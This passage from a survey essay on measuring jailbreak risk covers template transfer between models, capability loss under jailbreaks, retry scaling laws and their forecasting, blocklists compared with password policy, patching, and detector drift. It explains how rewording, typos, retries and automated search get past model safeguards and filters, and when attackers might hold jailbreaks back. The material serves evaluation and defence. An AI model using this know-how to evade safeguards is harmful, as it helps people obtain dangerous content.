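Two models that always agree on which prompts are alike score 1, and two that never agree score 0.

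For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues calculated how well a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance. No pair of very similar models had a low score, and some dissimilar pairs also had high scores, so similarity seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Similarity and score were more closely related among the largest models, those with at least 14 billion parameters.

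This correlation could have other causes, so they also changed the similarity directly. In three pairs, they trained one model on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, along with some of the first model's own earlier refusals. The two models became more alike, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more effective on the model it had imitated. The imitator never saw that model answer a harmful request, so it can't have learned the weakness from examples. But imitation may also change a model's style and how it follows instructions, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects from the change in representation.

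This account fits the 2025 competition's finding that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. It fits less easily with the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, unless those two models represent prompts quite differently. It also doesn't cover the filters that commercial services add to their models. Shared representations can therefore help explain why one text gets past the refusal training of several models, but not which company's service it will work on.

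### Do jailbroken models keep their abilities?

A template is less dangerous if it gets an answer but makes that answer useless. Earlier research found this loss of usefulness and named it the "jailbreak tax". FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much jailbreaks lower models' test scores in work at Anthropic, reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology, and compared each model's scores with and without a jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost an average of 7.7%. A model that normally gets 60% of questions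 right would get about 55% right after a 7.7% loss.

Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguised the text with a cipher, and weaker models often scored lower because they couldn't decode it. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues singled out, jailbreaks in ordinary language, such as role-plays, lowered the scores of every model above Haiku by less than 10%. Most templates that people share online use ordinary language, so a copied template that still works on a strong model probably makes the answer only slightly worse.

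On all five tests, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Someone looking for dangerous help could therefore do better by jailbreaking a strong model than by finding a somewhat weaker one that answers freely.

Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary trial on a task that required a series of actions, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. Five tests are too few to establish that losses grow with difficulty, but multiple-choice scores may well understate how much a jailbreak interferes with a long project. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak on each test, so their figures describe a persistent attacker better than a person who pastes in a template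 once.

Getting past Anthropic's filters was harder than preserving the model's abilities. On 25 harmful biology requests, the filters blocked most of the 28 jailbreaks nearly every time. Only an automated search method from expert researchers did well on both measures, evading the filters 92% to 100% of the time while lowering the model's score by less than 5%. The search takes expertise, but the jailbreaks it finds work on many questions, so someone who received them would not need that expertise.

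### Who can reuse a template?

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged on the new one, and attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. This reused jailbreak is the closest parallel to a common password, since the attacker needs only text that is already public.

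For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the evidence supports the narrower claim that anyone who had one of the universal templates in July 2026 could have expected answers to at least three quarters of the requests in some dangerous domain. Assembling such a template required either an expert or FAR.AI's software and at most a few hundred dollars. Timm and colleagues did not test whether a novice could have found one ready-made, because they avoided exact copies of public texts.

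A novice using a fixed template would probably have failed against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, since all 1,500 templates fell short on both models. Specialists may still be able to break them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. The time needed ranged from about ten minutes for some kinds of harmful content to five hours for biological misuse, and for some models it rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

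AI is also reducing the skill needed to use published research. Fang and colleagues built a system of AI agents to program their 30 attacks. The agents read each paper and wrote a working version in 28 minutes on average. The success rates of these versions differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points. A person with a similar system could try dozens of published methods without understanding them.

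A jailbreak's reach, usefulness and ease of use can vary separately. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a scale that rates each one. The automated search method against Anthropic's filters would presumably rate high on reach and usefulness, but finding such an attack is hard. The public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was extremely easy to use.

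A template can be dangerous without working on most models, because attackers choose which model to ask. As Timm and colleagues point out, someone stopped by one company's safeguards can try another company's model. If a template fails on three leading models but works on a fourth of similar ability, its average ASR across the four may look modest, but an attacker who knows about the fourth can use it and lose almost nothing.

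## What repeated attempts reveal that one attempt does not

An attacker who gets a refusal can switch to another model or try the same prompt again. Re-entering a wrong password always fails, but a language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that is refused once may get a harmful answer on the next attempt. How much an attacker gains by retrying depends on how the model's failures are spread across requests. An average attack success rate (ASR) hides this spread, just as it hides the spread across templates.

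### The failure rate after k attempts

Let p be the probability that a model answers a particular request on any one attempt. If attempts are independent, each fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Since p differs between requests, the expected share still unanswered after k attempts is the average of this quantity over all requests, written with an E:

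failure rate after k attempts = E[(1 − p)^k]

The ASR after k attempts is 1 minus this failure rate. For a single attempt it is the average of p, but for more attempts it depends on the whole distribution of p.

Suppose two models, D and E, each have a single-attempt ASR of 1%. Model D always answers the same 1% of requests and refuses the rest, while Model E has a 1% chance of answering any request on each attempt. After 100 attempts per request, D's ASR is still 1%, but E's is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. After 1,000 attempts, E has answered nearly every request.

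After 100 attempts, any model with a single-attempt ASR of 1% must have an ASR between 1% and 63.4%. Repeated attempts help an attacker most when every request is equally likely to succeed, and don't help at all when the successes all come from requests that the model always answers. Uneven success rates across requests therefore limit what an attacker gains by trying again, whereas uneven success rates across templates help an attacker who knows the best one. Model D isn't necessarily safer than E, though, because the requests it always answers may be the most dangerous ones, and an attacker needs only one attempt to get an answer to those.

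### Ten thousand answers to the same question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on a single attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
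| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 has the same single-attempt rate as models D and E, and its rate after 10,000 attempts falls between theirs. If it had answered every request 1% of the time, 10,000 attempts would have got an answer to all of the requests, but almost three quarters were never answered. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because on the single attempt each model always chose the most likely next word instead of choosing at random.

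Judge errors also accumulate over so many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it will mark about 63% of requests as broken after 10,000 attempts at each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. The right-hand column may therefore be too high.

More attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared attacks on GPT-4.1-mini using 159 harmful requests. An attack that makes small random changes to the prompt did worse on one attempt than one that uses a specially trained model, but was ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the other. A ranking of attacks therefore means little without the number of attempts.

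### How exponential decay becomes a power law

For any one request, failure becomes exponentially less likely with more attempts, since each attempt multiplies the probability of continued failure by 1 − p. But when researchers averaged over many requests, they found that the failure rate often fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law:

failure rate after k attempts ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants. Under a power law, making ten times as many attempts always divides the failure rate by 10^b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) that both patterns can hold at once if enough requests have a p close to zero. Attempts at the easy requests soon succeed, and the average then depends on the difficult ones.

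The exponent b comes from the density of p, which describes how common each value of p is among the requests. Suppose that near zero this density is about C × p^(b−1), where C is a constant. For large k, only small values of p matter, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). The failure rate is then approximately:

∫ e^(−kp) × C × p^(b−1) dp

Substituting u = kp takes k outside the integral:

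C × k^(−b) × ∫ e^(−u) × u^(b−1) du = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which doesn't depend on k. So the requests that survive k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and their share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density has this shape near zero.

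The table compares one request with two invented sets of requests whose density is exactly b × p^(b−1).

| Attempts | Chance that one request with p = 1% is still unanswered | Share unanswered, b = 1 | Share unanswered, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.1% | 44.1% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 1.0% | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 11.3% |

With b = 1, all values of p are equally common, and making ten times as many attempts cuts the number of unanswered requests to about a tenth. With b = 0.3, values near zero are much more common, and the same increase in attempts only halves the number of unanswered requests.

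Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation with existing data on repeated jailbreak attempts against versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, using 159 harmful requests. On individual requests, the failure rate fell exponentially for every model. The average failure rate followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B, where it fell faster. Attackers broke that model on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no group of very resistant requests to slow the average's decline.

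The exponent therefore depends on the test set as well as the model. Adding a few hundred requests that a model almost never answers would lower b without making the model safer. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because people design benchmarks with a wide range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to pursue a striking pattern.

### A challenge from open-weight models

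*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found no fixed power law in five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In tests of up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. At an exponent of 0.1, doubling the number of attempts breaks 7% of the remaining requests, while at 2 it breaks three quarters of them.

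Biroli explains this by proposing that p roughly follows a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. Such a distribution has too few values near zero to sustain a power law. Over a short range of attempts, the results can still look like a power law, so anyone who fits a fixed exponent to the first hundred attempts will overestimate how many requests still fail later.

Eventually the failure rate in these tests fell exponentially. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, had reported the same change when they added adversarial text to prompts, and they propose a more general formula:

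failure rate after k attempts ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of getting a harmful answer, μ is positive and the exponential term comes to dominate. Halder and colleagues think a strong attack creates such a minimum by making every request less safe.

Biroli attributes the change to the size of the test set instead. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the others have been broken, the failure rate depends only on that request and falls exponentially. When Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests, the change came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. But most of these experiments added random noise to the model's internal form of the prompt. Biroli's theory excludes the kind of optimised attack that Halder and colleagues used, so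 such an attack may still create a real minimum.

Biroli's absolute success rates are less reliable than the shape of the curve. A human check of one model's responses found that only 14% of those the main judge had marked as harmful were harmful, compared with 79% for a second judge, but the exponent rose with either judge. Nobody has repeated these tests on the largest commercial models, so a power law may still describe those reasonably well.

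### Forecasting more attempts from fewer

Testers can rarely run thousands of attempts on every request, so several groups have tried to predict the results from a smaller test. The obvious method, estimating each p from the observed successes and putting it into the formula, treats a request with no successes as perfectly safe. But if a request has a p of 0.2%, there is an 82% chance that 100 attempts will all fail and an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 will succeed.

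Feng and colleagues avoid this by assuming that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They estimate both from the number of successes on every request, including the zeros. The average failure rate then has an exact formula:

E[(1 − p)^k] = Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k)]

For large k this is a power law with exponent α. To predict the failure rate after N attempts, Feng and colleagues multiply the rate measured after n attempts by (n/N)^α. If 20% of requests are unanswered after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 8% should still be unanswered after 1,000.

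Researchers used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate (ASR) after 1,000 attempts, for twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The worst forecast was 6 percentage points too low.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the results forecasts poorly. The points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and they aren't equally precise. The results may also not follow a power law yet. Some of these fits predicted success rates above 100%. They also use a beta distribution, and they spend more of their attempts on the requests with the fewest successes, because those requests determine how the success rate grows with further attempts.

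The beta distribution is less accurate than the log-normal for longer-range forecasts. When Biroli used the first 100 attempts to predict results up to 10,000, the log-normal estimate of the share still unanswered was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the beta estimate was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on another. All these methods assume independent attempts, so they don't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

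### Forecasting the worst of many requests

A company also needs to know what will happen when users send far more requests than it tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to try to predict the highest p among as many as 90,000. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. For many distributions, plotting the logarithm of the share of requests above each score against the score itself gives close to a straight line at the high end, so they fit a line to these ten points and extend it.

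In tests with Claude models and requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. To save computing, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed one half 75% of the time.

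Jones and colleagues assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that their method tends to overestimate the risk, but can underestimate it if the test set lacks a rare kind of input that often causes failures. A newly posted template that works on nearly every request would be this kind of input.

### Measuring one very rare failure

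Other methods estimate p for a single request when it is tiny. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change with importance sampling, as testers can do for templates. If the altered version gives a particular answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence from the altered version counts as a thousandth of one. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

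To estimate how often still rarer events occur, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of the model to produce them more often (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). They tested this on events as rare as one in a billion, but only on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is precise enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar models.

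In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample from the original model, so they need no altered copy. They shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. An estimate of zero still needs caution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that methods which search for triggering prompts often find none for the rarest failures and so report a probability of zero.

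### Persistence and copying

Repeated attempts and shared templates expose different weaknesses. The ASR after k attempts measures the danger from a persistent attacker, who needs time or money but no special text. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, or 100 if p is 1%. The best-template ASR measures the danger from copying. Someone who copies a template that works 98% of the time usually needs only one attempt. A persistent attacker who succeeds on the five-hundredth attempt can share the answer, but anyone with a different request has to start again.

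An attacker who changes the wording between attempts can find a version worth copying. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to create a jailbreak. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective rewording raised the estimated p from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The lower figure is very uncertain, but at 28%, anyone who copied the new wording would need only three or four attempts on average. Unlike a template, the new wording works for only that request.

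On a large service, rare failures don't require a persistent attacker. If a million people each send one request with a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the model will give one harmful answer on average.

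## What happens when the commonest items are blocked

Websites can refuse the most common passwords, and AI companies can block the most common jailbreak templates. Both measures remove the attacker's easiest option. But the account's owner chooses the replacement for a refused password and has no reason to want one that is easy to guess, whereas an attacker whose template is blocked looks for another that works.

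### Blocklists, caps and second choices

A blocklist forbids passwords known to be common. If RockYou had banned its top ten, 2.05% of its users would have had to choose again. If they then chose in the same proportions as everyone else, the most common remaining password would belong to at most 0.052% of users, so min-entropy would rise from 6.8 to at least 10.9 bits. Ten guesses would open at most 0.52% of accounts instead of 2.05%.

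The same assumption explains why a minimum length can fail. If a rule blocks the first choices of a share R of users, each allowed password's share rises from p to p / (1 − R). A rule that blocked a fifth of users' first choices but still allowed the most common password would make that password 25% more common and lower min-entropy by 0.3 bits.

A cap on how many users can share a password directly limits the most common password. If at most a fraction c of users can have the same password, min-entropy is at least −log₂ c, and an attacker who makes β guesses per account can open at most β × c of the accounts. With a cap of one user in 100,000, min-entropy is at least 16.6 bits, and an attacker with ten guesses per account can open at most 0.01% of accounts.

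Unlike a blocklist, a cap keeps this guarantee whatever people choose next. If half of the RockYou users who wanted 123456 had chosen the same variation, it would have had a 0.45% share, limiting min-entropy to at most 7.8 bits. Under a cap, that variation would soon have reached the limit too.

Malone and Maher compare a cap of this kind, proposed by Schechter and colleagues, with a scheme of their own that evens out more of the distribution. In their scheme, the service counts how often people have asked for each password, whether or not they were allowed to use it. When someone asks for a new one, the service does the following:

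1. It picks a comparison password at random from all the different passwords it has seen.
2. It accepts the new password if people have asked for it no more often than for the comparison password.
3. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the comparison's count divided by the new password's count. If it refuses, it asks for another password and repeats the test.

Most distinct passwords on a list are rare, so the comparison password usually has a very low count. If that count is 1, a password with k earlier requests has a 1/k chance of acceptance. After 10,000 requests, the service will have accepted it about ten times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000).

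Malone and Maher got a similar result in a simulation that drew password choices for a million users from the RockYou list. The scheme cut the number of users sharing the most common passwords from over 1,000 to just over ten, which corresponds to a min-entropy of more than 16 bits. Users had to suggest only 1.28 passwords each on average.

The scheme also reduces the use of passwords ranked from about 10th to 1,000th, which a cap may not affect. Guessing them can raise an attacker's success rate from a fraction of a percent to a few percent. But the simulation assumes that people whose password is refused choose a new one independently of their first choice.

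Both the cap and the scheme require the service to keep counts, which an attacker could steal and use as a list of good guesses. One remedy is to store the counts in a compact table where different passwords share entries, so anyone searching it for popular passwords also gets false matches. Malone and Maher's table also has the advantage of recording the passwords people asked for rather than the ones they ended up with.

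### What people choose after a refusal

NIST, whose old entropy guideline failed badly on the RockYou list, now requires services to check each new password against a blocklist of commonly used, expected or compromised passwords (*Digital Identity Guidelines*, 2025). If the password is on the list, the service must explain the refusal and ask for a different one. The list may include passwords from earlier leaks, dictionary words, and terms such as the service's name or the username.

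The list should be long enough to cover the passwords an attacker is likely to try before reaching the limit on failed attempts. NIST says a very large list adds little, because the limit stops the attacker anyway. The guidelines set a minimum length of 15 characters where a password is the only protection, or eight where the user also needs a second proof of identity. They prohibit rules about composition, such as requiring a mixture of letters and symbols.

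RockYou's ten most common passwords all have fewer than 15 characters, so the length rule alone would exclude them. The blocklist would then have to catch whichever long passwords became popular in their place.

Services compare only the whole password with the blocklist, so adding one character to a forbidden password may be enough to get it accepted. NIST requires services to give advice on choosing a strong password, and considers this particularly important after a refusal because it discourages trivial changes. *DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2020) cites earlier research showing that people dislike strict rules and often respond in predictable ways. Banning dictionary words, for example, raised entropy less than expected.

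One possible reason is that few people would have chosen most of those words as passwords. Malone and Maher found that fewer than 15,000 of more than 220,000 dictionary words appeared as passwords in a leak from the publisher Gawker. A blocklist of real passwords from earlier leaks would be shorter and would stop more of the passwords people choose.

The figures for second choices are too optimistic because users pick predictable replacements, but a blocklist can still help. An attacker guesses fewer users' passwords unless a large share of those whose first choice was blocked pick the same few replacements.

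### Slowing down popular guesses

A service can also make popular passwords harder to try. Many services lock an account after three or ten wrong attempts, whichever passwords were tried. DALock, proposed by Blocki and Zhang, also factors in how popular each wrong password is. After each wrong attempt, it adds the estimated share of users who have that password to a running total for the account, and it locks the account when the total passes a threshold.

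An attacker's chance of opening an account is the sum of the shares of accounts that use each password tried, so the threshold limits almost exactly that chance. Someone who half remembers an elaborate password can keep trying, because their mistakes will be unusual and add almost nothing to the total.

In one simulation, the attacker's success rate was 0.05% with DALock, compared with 1% when accounts locked after ten wrong attempts. DALock locked out 0.08% of users who weren't under attack, while a limit of three attempts locked out 4%. But DALock can't stop a correct first guess, so a service would still want to ban the most popular passwords.

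An AI company could similarly count the known jailbreak templates each account submits. Ordinary users would rarely send one, so a few in a row would be a good reason to review the account. The count would miss anyone whose templates the company doesn't recognise.

### OpenAI's update of November 2023

Shen and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) of the same templates on three versions of GPT-3.5. Their results allow a rare comparison of the model before and after a late 2023 update that stopped popular templates from working.

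| Version of GPT-3.5 | No template | Large families: average | Large families: best | Smaller families: average | Smaller families: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

On the November version, 39 of the 55 templates from large families (70.9%) had an ASR below 0.1, including those that had previously worked best. The model refused such templates even when the request was to add 1 and 1, so it seems to have reacted to the template itself. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added a safeguard without announcing it.

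The model answered harmful questions without a template as often as before. Using a typical popular template now worked much less often than asking directly, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.103 compared with 0.416.

Templates from large families worked slightly better than the others in March but worse by November. One would expect this if the safeguard concentrated on well-known texts. The average ASR of the obscure templates also fell by three quarters, but the highest ASR among them fell only from 1.000 to 0.867. Three of the 129 obscure templates still had an ASR above 0.8, and an attacker needed only one of them.

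Small changes to the wording also weakened the safeguard. When Shen and colleagues added typing errors to 10% of the words, the success rate of the best large-family template rose from 0.477 to 0.857. Five other methods of altering the text raised it to between 0.517 and 0.778. The methods took an average of 1.6 to 3.3 attempts to do better than the original wording. Software made the changes, so they required little skill.

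Rewording also raised the average ASR of the large-family templates, from 0.103 to as much as 0.388, still slightly below the ASR for asking without a template. The safeguard therefore still helped against people who copied a template without knowing which ones worked best, even if they reworded it.

### Moving to the next template

The benefit of blocking a template depends on what the people using it do next. Suppose a template accounts for a share q of attempts and has an ASR of s. If its users give up, blocking it lowers the popularity-weighted ASR by q × s. If they all switch to a template with an ASR of t, the reduction is only q × (s − t).

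On the invented model B, 30% of attempts use a template that works 98% of the time, and every other template works 1% of the time. Blocking the popular template lowers the popularity-weighted ASR by 0.30 × (0.98 − 0.01), or 29 percentage points, even if everyone who used it switches to another. If the template they switched to worked 95% of the time, the reduction would be only 0.9 points.

GPT-3.5 in early 2023 was much closer to the second case. Thirty-one of the tested templates had an ASR above 0.95, so OpenAI would have had to block all of them to bring the highest ASR down to that level. Shen and colleagues also hadn't tested every template in circulation.

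Their tests of separate filters show that tracking only the best template can be misleading. OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks a model's answers, lowered that template's ASR from 0.994 to 0.563, but lowered the average over all 55 templates by only 0.091. The 37 templates that scored above 0.8 without the filter could therefore have fallen by at most 0.135 on average, so at least one must still have had an ASR above 0.66. With the filter on, an attacker would have done better to switch to that template.

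An owner whose first choice of password is on the blocklist will usually choose a less common one, which makes the account harder to break into. Jailbreak attackers, however, share information about which templates work and have every reason to switch to the strongest one that isn't blocked.

Not all users will switch to another prompt at once, though. In the WildChat log, Do Anything Now had both the most users and the lowest success rate of the seven best-known jailbreaks, which means many people were trying a prompt that seldom worked. Blocking a popular template can protect a model for as long as people keep copying it, particularly against novices who don't know where to find another.

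### Detectors that retrain themselves

A blocklist of exact texts misses reworded templates, so developers also train detectors to recognise jailbreaks in general. These detectors can become outdated as templates change. Piet and colleagues measured how quickly this happens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

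To keep a detector current without paying people to label new prompts, the researchers had it label each week's new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, then retrained it as if all those labels were correct. Over the whole period, this version missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. The version they never retrained missed 4.2% of jailbreaks at the same false-alarm rate. Weekly retraining on human labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own labels.

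Self-training works only if the detector's own labels are nearly always right, which requires enough human-labelled data at the start and frequent updates. With one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, even at a higher false-alarm rate of 0.3%. When it also retrained monthly instead of weekly, it missed 4.4%, almost as many as a detector that never changed.

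Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can be a problem when jailbreaks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a million prompts contain 1,000 jailbreaks, and the detector catches 997 of them. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so about half of its alarms are false.

These results assume that attackers don't design jailbreaks to evade the detector. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from the simulation based on JailbreakChat votes, so they repeated the same 76 templates. The detector therefore mostly had to recognise old templates with new requests, along with new templates that gradually became popular.

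Attackers who kept changing a template until it got through would break that assumption. The detector would label the successful version harmless and then train on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues also tried two automated attacks that were not in the training data, and the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers.

A second system, called active monitoring, is meant for jailbreaks of an unfamiliar kind. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the request in the user's prompt with ten other harmful requests, one at a time. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it classifies the text as a jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the same two attacks, because it tests what a template does rather than how it is worded.

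Active monitoring missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks on the main data at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new threats for people to examine. It also acts only after the model has given a harmful answer. A new template would therefore work at least once, but the developer could then block it before many people copied it.

### How long public templates keep working

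Developers can read the same forums as attackers, so we might expect public templates to stop working soon after they appear. Some recent evidence supports this. According to Davies, the UK AI Security Institute's testers broke one model in ten minutes using a public attack they already knew, but took more than seven hours to break a model released six months later.

0DIN, a programme that pays researchers who report jailbreaks, reruns its collection of known jailbreaks on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN finished testing.

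The fall from 130 to 91 means at least 91 known jailbreaks still worked after the model changed. Hall doesn't give the size of the collection, so the counts can't be turned into success rates. The counts are also consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, since a jailbreak that works on one kind of request may fail on most others.

Some developers leave public jailbreak templates unpatched. *Security Stress Test* showed that exact public prompts still worked against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

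Blocking a jailbreak prompt also leaves the technique behind it available. The rewordings of 2023 are a small-scale example. More recently, FAR.AI built universal templates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly from published techniques. A blocked prompt is useless to someone who can only copy and paste, but it may still be a good starting point for someone who can reword or recombine it.

Developers can try to block the technique instead, but this affects more users who mean no harm. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), within about three weeks of the model's release the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

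When a site refuses a common password, the user loses a minute choosing another, but a broad jailbreak filter can interrupt people's work repeatedly. A developer can avoid most of these interruptions by blocking only exact texts, but reworded prompts are then more likely to get through.

None of these results gives a typical lifetime for a public template. Finding one would require testing the same templates on the same service at regular intervals. Shen and colleagues came closest by testing three versions of GPT-3.5. The templates worked almost as well on the June version as on the March version, then mostly failed on the November version. A template's lifetime may depend less on its age than on when the developer next changes the safeguards.

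The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* makes a further argument, that the strongest jailbreaks may not be in public collections at all. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and patch, so an attacker may prefer to save it for a more capable model. The essay assumes that the chance of a jailbreak still working halves every h months, and that its usefulness grows by one unit each time model capabilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then:

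2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

This is highest at Δ = h / ln 2 − τ, or at zero if that is negative. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year should wait 13 months. If the half-life is less than about three months, the attacker should use it immediately. The half-life is an assumption in this model, so the calculation can't show whether attackers are holding jailbreaks back.

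Waiting makes sense mainly for an attacker who has kept the jailbreak private. Once a jailbreak is public, other people will use it and draw the developer's attention to it, so one attacker gains little by waiting.

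## What safety evaluations report now

A low average attack success rate (ASR) is most misleading when readers can't work out how well the best templates did, which is often the case with public benchmarks. Papers that introduce new attacks tend to have the opposite fault of reporting the best result without the average. Developers and government testers publish a mix of averages, counts of universal jailbreaks and the time it took to find one.

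### Attack papers report the best setting

Many published attacks have adjustable settings, such as how many times to reword a prompt. Maple and colleagues complain that papers tend to report only a few settings and feature the most successful one, which later papers then treat as the strength of the whole attack. A reader of such a paper sees the weakest tail but can't tell how typical it is. They propose that papers also publish union coverage, the share of requests answered under at least one setting, and a second measure:

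variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

Variant sensitivity is 0 if every setting works equally well and close to 1 if only one of many settings works. Maple and colleagues ran a cipher-based attack with 36 combinations of settings on 100 harmful requests to show what the two measures add.

| Model | Best setting | Mean of 36 settings | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
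| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Against Llama-3.1-8B, one setting of the attack worked on about one request in six, and the 36 settings together worked on more than two in five. The attack looks almost harmless if only the mean is reported.

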